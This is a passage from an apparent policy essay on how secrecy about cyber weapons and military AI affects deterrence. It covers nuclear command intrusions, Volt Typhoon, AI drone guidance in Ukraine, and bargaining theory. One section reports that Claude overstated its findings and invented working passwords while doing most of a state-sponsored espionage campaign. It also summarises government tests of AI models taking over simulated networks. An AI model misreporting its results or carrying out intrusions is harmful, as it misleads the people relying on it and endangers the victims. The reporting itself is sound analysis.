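Their other cases are shorter and partly rest on weaker evidence. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had strong reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released recordings of Soviet air defence radio after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The recordings exposed a Soviet lie,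 and the method used to obtain them was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, which were slow to change.

Governments can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. A navy, for example, can convince its rivals that it can hit ships at a certain distance without giving them the technical data (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as cases of deliberate disclosure. Green and Long describe an apparent American effort to let Soviet officials learn that stealth worked while feeding them false details. As late as 1988, the CIA had seen no Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft. The claim of deception comes partly from a man who helped run the effort, so it deserves some caution.

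This middle course is harder in cyber operations. A stealth aircraft may remain difficult to detect even when everybody knows it exists, but a power company that learns of an intruder in its network can start searching the same day. By Green and Long's reasoning, states should hide most cyber capabilities and reveal mainly those they can replace. In *Correspondence*, a published exchange about Green and Long's article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss another drawback of revealing capabilities, the risk that the technology will spread. The Shadow Brokers affair shows how serious that risk can be for software.

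Secrecy may also lead a government to misjudge its own hidden strength as well as its rival's. Many participants in classified American war games do not have clearance for the most secret programmes, so the games use stand-ins for them. Green and Long quote one designer who compared these stand-ins to "magic pixie dust". Players must trust that the capability exists and will work. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

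### Why defensive intrusions look like preparations for attack

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, whose response then frightens the first. Buchanan argues that this happens in cyberspace for three connected reasons. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack, even purely as a deterrent, must break into the target long before it decides whether to attack. States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. And a state that discovers an intruder has good reason to fear sabotage, because access gained for spying or defence can often be used for that too.

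Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden contain an example of a defensive intrusion. Buchanan recounts that the NSA, trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers, broke into five of the computers they worked from. It found their new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of White House officials. Such intelligence let the agency block attacks before they arrived. It once stopped an attempt by Chinese hackers against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

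If the Chinese operators had noticed the intrusion, they would have seen only that Americans were inside their computers, and nothing in the intrusion itself would have proved that its purpose was defensive. A state can often watch for a conventional attack from a distance, and Lawfare contrasts cyber defence with the use of spy satellites. A satellite can photograph a missile base but can't disable it, whereas an intruder may be able to both spy on a network and disable it.

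Volt Typhoon is the best-known current case of this problem. Microsoft gave that name in 2023 to a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam, which hosts important military bases. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

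The agencies had to infer the hackers' purpose, since nothing had been switched off. The agencies told companies how to find and remove the intruders, and this response is why exposure is so damaging to an attacker. But the director of CISA warned at the time that investigators had probably found only a small part of the activity. The United States therefore knew that China had such access, but not how much of it remained.

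In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had come close to acknowledging the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took their indirect remarks as a warning about American support for Taiwan. If the report is accurate, it fits Green and Long's argument fairly well. Washington had already exposed the operation, so Beijing could hint at it without giving up much more, and any access that remained hidden made the hint more threatening.

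The United States has faced the same suspicion. Defense One (2017) noted that a president could use American implants in Russian networks simply to weaken Russia, whatever their original purpose. Russian officials would therefore have reason to treat the implants as offensive and respond in kind. Each government has to infer the other's intentions from much the same evidence.

### Hidden access to nuclear command

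Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that warns a government of attack and carries its orders to nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a rival has clear incentives to break into this system, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to weaken the nuclear forces in war. Gartzke and Lindsay are most concerned about an intrusion that succeeds and stays secret.

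Suppose two nuclear states confront each other over an island. The first has secretly gained the ability to block the second's launch orders from reaching its missiles, so it believes it can safely stand firm. The second believes its deterrent still works, so it also stands firm and takes risks it would not accept if it knew the truth. The first state cannot correct this mistake without revealing its capability, and the second would then repair its communications. Both may prefer a compromise to war, but they now disagree about how a war would go.

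Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in such a crisis depending on whether the attacker has got in and whether the target notices and can repair the damage. The middle column also covers false alarms, in which the target wrongly believes there has been an intrusion.

| What the target notices | Attacker has not got in | Attacker has got in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War through false confidence |
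| An intrusion it cannot repair | Attacker can bluff, or target may strike early | Attacker can coerce, or target may strike early |
| An intrusion it repairs | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

Other writers worry more about cases in which the target notices. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that in a war with Russia, the United States might wrongly conclude that Russian hackers were attacking its early warning system. Because that system also supplies data for missile defence, the paper argues, Washington might read the supposed attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a frightened government might shoot first, but they point out that it might instead compromise, having learned that it is weaker than it thought. A government unaware of its weakness has no such reason for caution. War games reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also point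 to overconfidence, though by the attacker.

The argument depends on whether such an intrusion can work, and outsiders have very little evidence about that. The command that watches North America for missile attack once received signs of a nuclear strike because somebody had loaded a training tape into the live system. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that an attacker could in principle cause such an error deliberately. They also note that the command discovered its mistakes, and that an attacker would have to gather intelligence, plan the operation and avoid detection. A state that lost its communications would try to restore them, so attacking command systems would make most sense just before attacking the weapons themselves.

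They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to break into the weak state's systems and the weak state is less likely to notice. They also consider a crisis between the United States and China dangerous, since China has a reasonable chance of detecting an intrusion but might not grasp its full extent. They expect two states with strong defences to be safer. They think cyber operations slightly increase the very small risk of nuclear war, which still worries them because such a war would be so destructive.

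### Evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

*The Age of AI* appeared before AI systems could carry out much of a network intrusion by themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a system doing so against real targets. The company, an American AI developer, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

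Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The investigation confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, listing passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. These figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could not see what else the group was doing.

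The group used mostly ordinary tools that anyone could obtain. It lost access to Claude when Anthropic closed the accounts, but it probably did not lose a rare secret comparable to Stuxnet's four flaws. Disclosure does less damage to an attacker whose strength is searching many networks quickly than to one that depends on a single hidden flaw.

The British government's AI Security Institute has measured similar abilities under controlled conditions. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,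 compared with 16 for the next best model.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

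The institute also used separate, narrower tasks to estimate how fast models were improving. It rated each model by the length of task the model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then did much better than that trend predicted. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could no longer use the test to find the model's limits.

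Neither simulated network had anyone defending it. The models started with access to the network, and they faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A military command network should be much harder to attack than these simulations, though a water company that has neglected its security might not be.

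In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

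Foreign governments can read all of this, so they know roughly what leading American models can do. That is far more than the United States knew about Soviet missile production in 1959. They do not know which flaws the models have found, whether an American agency has an unrestricted version, or where it has used one. Publishing the ratings is rather like revealing a missile's range while hiding its design, to use Holmes's example, although companies and test institutes publish them for safety rather than deterrence.

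Published ratings also go out of date without warning. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but quite different results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partner organisations had already received the stronger one. An analyst abroad who relied on the April figures would have underestimated the model these partners were using.

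### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can help an attacker find new software flaws to replace those that defenders repair. But it can also help defenders find and repair flaws that a rival has been secretly keeping for a future war. The rival then loses part of its capability without ever having shown it, and the defenders may never learn that anyone else knew about the flaws.

Before these systems existed, stored flaws lasted a long time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 of them and estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 per cent of a given store within a year. If that rate stayed constant, half the store would still be undisclosed after about twelve years. If defenders using AI found half of it every year instead, a government would have to rebuild its store continually, and a judgement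 about relative cyber strength might be wrong within months.

The AI Security Institute says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on doing this. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Operators of power stations and waterworks may run the same equipment for decades and be reluctant to interrupt it. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't yet installed it.

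Repairing a flaw doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who has already used it, because someone who entered a network years ago may since have acquired valid passwords or a second way in. Access like Volt Typhoon's could therefore outlast a large campaign of repairs, while flaws that a state had stored but not yet used would disappear.

AI's net effect on secrecy is hard to predict. In Green and Long's terms, AI makes individual flaws less unique, so a state might risk exposing one to make a threat believable. But AI also helps the opponent respond faster, so the state would lose more by exposing a flaw. The faster response would probably matter more for a military network with skilled staff, and the reduced uniqueness for old, poorly maintained civilian systems. Nobody outside governments has the evidence to test this. A state that expects its stored flaws to be repaired soon would also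 have a reason to use them early, for example to gain lasting access.

### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

The main objection to this argument is that hidden cyber strength has mattered less than its secrecy suggests. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that states mostly use cyber operations, as they have long used spies, to steal and exploit information, undermine an opponent's institutions, sabotage some of its equipment and prepare sources for a future war. Rivals have done these things to each other for centuries without treating each discovery as a reason to fight.

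The public record largely supports him. Iran did not answer Stuxnet with armed force, although American officials blamed it for later attacks on the websites of American banks. In December 2015 hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, but Ukraine did not change its policy towards Moscow. North Korean hackers came closer to coercion in 2014, when they attacked Sony's film studio over a comedy about their country's leader. Sony cancelled the film's release but reversed the decision within days.

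Armed retaliation is rare too. In 2015 an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Both countries were already in armed conflict with the groups they struck. Cyber operations may sometimes replace force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

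The disclosure problem helps explain this record. A government that cannot describe its weapon has trouble making a clear threat with it. To coerce anyone, it must also say what it wants, and Blagden argues that these demands reveal interests that the victim can threaten in return, even if the attacker stays anonymous. Theft requires neither a threat nor a demand, so it is much better suited to secrecy.

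Gartzke and Lindsay accept most of the sceptical case. They describe Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout as operations in which stronger states probed weaker ones for years and then showed restraint. But they think fear of conventional or nuclear retaliation limits how severe cyberattacks get. If so, past restraint depends partly on each side's confidence in the forces that would retaliate, and hidden access to nuclear command would weaken those forces.

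The record also contains no war between great powers, the event the agencies believe Volt Typhoon was preparing for. Rovner's definition of an intelligence contest can include such preparations, but it does not settle how much damage they would do. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might expect to cut off power and water to American bases in the first days, while American commanders might believe they had found the intruders in time. Neither side could test its belief beforehand without revealing something to the other.

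## Why the military value of AI is hard to measure

Even the owner of an AI weapon may not know how powerful it is, as Kissinger and his co-authors warned. By contrast, a state that has secretly broken into a rival's network knows roughly what it has gained, even if nobody else does. A rival could learn something by stealing an AI weapon's test results, but those results would not show how the weapon performs against an enemy trying to defeat it.

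### What a rival cannot see

Suppose two countries each own 1,000 attack drones of the same make. Pilots steer the first country's drones all the way to the target, and 20 per cent of flights succeed. The second country's drones have software that steers the last stretch, and 60 per cent of flights succeed.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that an outsider can count | 1,000 | 1,000 |
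| Success per sortie | 20% | 60% |
| Expected hits if every drone flies once | 200 | 600 |
| Drones needed for a 90% chance of hitting a given target | 11 | 3 |
| Targets the fleet can attack to that standard | 90 | 333 |

The fourth row assumes that each drone hits or misses independently of the others. The chance that eleven of Fleet A's drones all miss is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 per cent. For three of Fleet B's drones, it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent.

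Fleet A would need 3,000 drones to match Fleet B's expected number of hits. An analyst who miscounted Fleet A by 10 per cent would misjudge its expected total by 20 hits, but one who did not know which software it used could be wrong by 400. If Fleet A's owner installed the better software overnight, the airfield would look the same in the morning, but a rival's estimate that was right the day before would be too low by a factor of three.

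*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms that sell AI guidance separately from the drone. One of them, The Fourth Law, makes a camera and small computer board for about $50 to $100 that fits where the front camera normally sits. Fitting another firm's kit to a new type of drone can take several weeks. From a distance, though, a drone with the kit would be hard to tell from one without it.

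Russia can study the drones it captures. According to CSIS, an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much slower to reproduce.

The owner of Fleet B might want its rival to know about the improvement. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that a threat deters only through what the adversary perceives. If the rival still believes that Fleet B hits 20 per cent of the time, the better software does nothing to deter it. The owner could invite foreign officers to watch an exercise. The guidance would still work afterwards, unlike a secret flaw in a computer network, which can be fixed once revealed. But the officers would leave with some idea of what to camouflage.

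Even without AI, the number of drones is a poor guide to the damage they will do. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that in each month from April to December 2025, between 11.5 and 18.7 per cent of the drones Russia launched hit something. The share fell to about 5 per cent in some very large or deep attacks and reached 66 per cent on 9 August. Better software adds to this uncertainty because it can change the success rate of a whole fleet at once.

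### What the owner may not know

Suppose Fleet B's owner got its figure of 60 per cent from 100 test sorties, 60 of which succeeded. Allowing for chance, the true success rate under those test conditions is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. More flights would narrow that range, but they would not show how well the fleet performs in conditions the tests left out.

If 90 per cent of Fleet B's drones reach the target area, the software recognises the target in 80 per cent of those cases, and it steers the drone to a hit on 83 per cent of the targets it recognises, about 60 per cent of sorties succeed. Suppose the opponent then covers its vehicles with unfamiliar netting and sets out inflatable copies, so that the software recognises the real target only 27 per cent of the time. The success rate falls to about 20 per cent. Fleet B is now no better than Fleet A, although its owner still believes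 that it is three times as good.

The drones would also tend to fail together, because copies of the same program have the same blind spots, while human pilots make different mistakes. If the drones' misses were independent, 1,000 sorties with a 60 per cent hit rate would almost always produce between 570 and 630 hits. If instead there is a one-in-four chance that the opponent has already found netting that cuts the total to about 200, the average forecast is 500 hits, but the actual result will be about 600 or about 200. The owner may not learn which until the fighting starts.

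The US Air Force saw a failure like this in an experiment that Defense One reported in December 2021. Its target-recognition software had learned to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried by the misplaced confidence than by the errors.

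An opponent who looks for such failures can find them quickly. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how American engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having a squad of US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Some used tricks that would not have fooled a human guard: two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

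This was a small test of an early system, but researchers have found similar weaknesses in much stronger programs. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. The program was otherwise weak and lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur who worked with the team, learned its method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Later training to remove the weakness protected against the known attack but not against newly trained attackers.

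The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, but an army can't freely test an enemy's drones before a war, so some weaknesses would probably go unnoticed until the first weeks of fighting. After that, both sides learn fast. CSIS describes how Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their target-recognition software as Russian decoys and camouflage change.

Militaries misjudged their own weapons long before AI. In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode. The navy took until late 1943 to fix all of the torpedo's faults, partly because it had done so little live testing before the war. Once the navy ran proper tests, however, engineers could trace each fault to a particular part. Faults in a trained AI system are harder to trace because they lie in millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and the system's behaviour may change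 again after the next round of training.

The owner can also underestimate its software. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, observes that a general-purpose model may fail a task when given little computing time and succeed when given a lot. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, and a government would have to keep testing at greater expense to find the model's limits.

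### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides most of the public evidence on AI in conventional combat. Much of it concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. Most carry explosives and are destroyed when they strike. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore lose control in the last few seconds before impact, when steering matters most.

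Terminal guidance is software that takes over for the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One program then follows the target through the camera's images while another steers the drone towards it, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails. Automatic target recognition is used earlier, to find objects and label them as, for example, tanks or trucks. CSIS reports that target recognition had a typical range of about one kilometre in combat by early 2025, up from 300 metres.

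The best-known measured effect also comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) was repeating this finding when it wrote that AI had made hits three or four times more likely, so its figure is not a second measurement.

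This figure deserves some caution because it comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. A hit within a "reasonable radius" also counted as a success, though it might damage a tank without destroying it. The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators put the success rate of ordinary FPV missions at 10 to 15 per cent, but highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. Terminal guidance might roughly double a highly skilled pilot's success rate, while a beginner's could rise fivefold or more.

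To measure the military value of AI in drones, a foreign observer would need to know how good the pilots were as well as how many drones had the software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of almost two million that it produced that year. Even if all 10,000 had reached the front, they would have been about 0.5 per cent of the year's production.

The technology then spread. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, still described the new drone variants in Ukraine as having only limited AI features. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for larger winged drones that attack supply routes. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these winged drones a year. One model, the American-developed Hornet, can search an area and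 track targets by itself after launch, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). A weapons expert at Janes, a defence information company, said that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

Outsiders can see some of the results. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres made 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. It is hard to derive a success rate from this without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched. Ukraine's defence ministry counted far more strikes, 819,737 confirmed on video in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), but that total covers drones of every kind, with or without AI.

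AI's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes in a war. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits Ukraine's progress in the spring of 2026 largely to precise drones in large numbers. But drones already caused 75 to 85 per cent of the casualties near the front before then, and by that spring Ukraine had more drones, longer range and better software. No published estimate isolates the software's effect on the course of the war.

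In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one specialist expects drones to need an operator for the foreseeable future. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without contact could turn a drone against friendly troops or civilians. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as a person would. New camouflage can therefore defeat it, and its makers need a constant supply of recent pictures.

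### Software that helps commanders choose targets

Military headquarters also use AI in decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes actions while a person keeps the formal decision. An article on Ubirata Online describes American forces using AI to identify and track objects, running language models on classified networks, and planning faster with AI in operations against Iran. The article reports no measured effect of AI on the outcome of those operations.

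The best-documented American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It now combines images with other data and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. NATO bought a version in March 2025.

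Speed and staffing are easier to measure than accuracy. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the same corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or about 30 per cent in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and the software has very likely improved since. Still, a rival that knew only that the corps had Maven would know little about its value, which depended on the weather and on whether soldiers checked its suggestions.

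An army's own figures for the accuracy of its AI can also be hard to verify. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for its analysts. Outsiders cannot repeat the check, and even the army's own staff could only compare the system's classifications with their own judgement.

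According to an analysis on theins.co, many AI agents understate the uncertainty of their recommendations, partly because their makers design them to inspire confidence. A commander might then be more certain about the enemy's position than the evidence justifies, and have no way to tell from the screen.

### What outsiders can still measure

Rivals can still estimate the size of each other's data centres from above, because a large site needs its own power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates for big American sites, using satellite images and building permits. It counts the cooling units and estimates how much heat they can remove, which roughly shows how much electricity the computers inside can use.

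An analyst can estimate the number of chips at a site from its power capacity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. The estimate will be wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong type of chip or if half the building is empty.

Public tests are a second source of evidence. Companies and independent groups give many models the same problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, and publish the scores. Pruet and colleagues note that a model that improves markedly at one of these subjects has usually improved at the others too. A high public score is therefore some evidence that the model is also strong in areas with no public tests.

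The scores suggest that rivals are fairly close. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Both estimates predate the strongest models of 2026. Pruet and colleagues write that only a few countries produce frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their date), but many groups are not far behind.

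Copying helps keep the gap between rivals small, as Soviet espionage did with the atomic bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) consider it almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the answers of Western models. They give no proof, and the claim supports their argument that China would cheat on any agreement. But the method is well known, and a rival can use it without seeing the original model's code.

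According to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Russia takes existing AI tools for drones, tries them in combat and spreads the ones that work through its forces. Ukrainian firms also build on free image-recognition software. Because the two armies start from the same public programs and fight each other every day, neither is likely to keep a large lead in drone AI for long.

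A lag of seven months is shorter than any of the gaps between the great powers' first tests of atomic bombs, thermonuclear devices and long-range missiles, which counts against a strong version of the claim that AI has ended the era in which rivals kept pace. However, a month matters more now than it did then. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks in early 2026, a rival seven months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader could.

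### What public scores leave out

Public AI scores come mostly from problems with clear answers and no opponent. A high score does not show how a model would cope with jammed radios, false reports and an enemy who wants it to fail. The scores also rank the wrong software for some military purposes. Ukrainian developers, for example, mostly train small models on small sets of images so that they can run on cheap chips inside a drone. A country could lead the world in frontier models and still have worse drone guidance than an army with more recent pictures of the enemy's trucks.

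Data centres are misleading in the same way. Pruet and colleagues point out that important advances could happen in a small data centre and be essentially impossible to see from outside. Even at a large site, outsiders cannot see what the computers are being used for. Dodge and Hochberg describe one model that could produce a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design in one day "with no inspectable change in inventory".

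Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would capture more than the size of buildings. National Inference Compute would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce output from models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to take over computing power for a national purpose and that power being ready for use. A country with many private data centres but no plan for using them in an emergency would have high National Inference Compute and a long Compute Mobilization Latency. Nobody yet publishes either figure for the great powers, and the latency would depend on government plans that are probably secret.

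The strongest models may not appear in the public rankings. Delaney expects foreign abilities to become harder to judge once developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. Access to some models has already been restricted. Dodge and Hochberg describe limits that companies placed on their own cyber models. They also describe a June 2026 letter in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, after which the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. By September it was selling a newer Fable model, according to 9to5Mac. An analyst in Beijing who followed only public releases would have had a gap of several months in the record.

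Finally, a country can have a good model without having an army that can use it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends less on the technology than on how well they absorb it. A navy's captains may distrust its excellent software, but the software's public scores would be the same as if they used it every day.

### Using AI to read a rival

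AI also gives intelligence services new ways to find out what a rival has. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images. With its help, searching a large coastal region took 42 minutes instead of about 60 hours, and was about as accurate as a search by human experts. American analysts had too few photographs during the missile gap, but analysts now have far more than people can look at. A program that is right most of the time is very useful for this work, because a person can check each site it suggests.

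A Ukrainian AI system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and links them to other reports on a map. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labour needed by 99 per cent. This is the company's own estimate, and it measures labour saved, not the accuracy of the resulting intelligence.

Cai, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that AI could collect fuller battlefield information, which would increase transparency and trust between rivals and weaken the motive to start a war. Cai adds that false information could instead make each side seem more threatening. Inflatable tanks already confuse both people and programs in Ukraine. A state that knew its rival relied on software to search satellite images could design decoys to fool it.

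So far, AI has mostly helped with things that were already visible or audible, such as missile sites, vehicles and telephone calls. It has revealed much less about how well another country's software works. Pruet and colleagues think this could change, and distinguish two sorts of secrets that AI might uncover without theft. One concerns people, such as what a cabinet decided about a war, which a model might infer from the public behaviour of those involved. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told them that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations".

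The other sort of secret concerns the physical world or mathematics, where anyone clever enough can make the same discovery. British intelligence secretly invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a key, some years before academics independently discovered and published it. An AI system might reproduce a rival's secret weapon design in the same way. OpenAI staff present this as an open question and give no example of a model that has done it. The company builds such systems and has an interest in how governments see them.

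If AI does become good at this, it will not necessarily leave both sides better informed. Pruet and colleagues think secrets could become harder to keep while a rival's progress becomes harder to see. A government that used AI to work out how to track its rival's ships would probably keep quiet about it, as Britain did while it was reading Enigma messages.

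## How an uncertain or fast-changing balance can lead to war

Governments can misjudge each other's AI without going to war. War destroys things that a settlement would leave intact, so even a government that expects to win should prefer a deal that gives it most of what it wants. Fearon (1995) therefore argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that to explain a war between governments that weigh losses and risks sensibly, one must show why they could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

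*The Age of AI* warns that war through miscalculation is most likely when rivals' estimates of strength diverge. Fearon's model can be used to calculate how far they must diverge for war to occur. In the model, war can also start when both sides judge each other's strength correctly.

### Why rivals can usually make a deal

Suppose states A and B both claim a stretch of sea whose gas fields are worth 100, and they can divide the income in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything and the war costs each side 10. Both think A has a 55 per cent chance of winning. War is worth 55 − 10 = 45 to A and 45 − 10 = 35 to B. A is better off settling for any share above 45, and B for any share above 35, so both prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 65 to war.

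Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width here is 20, the combined cost of the war. If A's chance of winning were 90 per cent, the range would run from 80 to 100. B would get a much worse deal, but it would still do better than if it fought. In this model an unequal balance of power doesn't cause war by itself.

The result assumes that leaders dislike gambling on defeat and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks it can usually be divided in principle, since states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made territory much harder to trade, as Fearon accepts.

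### Rivals who are both confident

Now suppose that A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent. A will not accept less than 70 − 10 = 60. B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. B will therefore offer A at most 50, and no division of the income satisfies both.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Room for a deal |
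|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| 70% | 55% | 60 | 65 | 5 |
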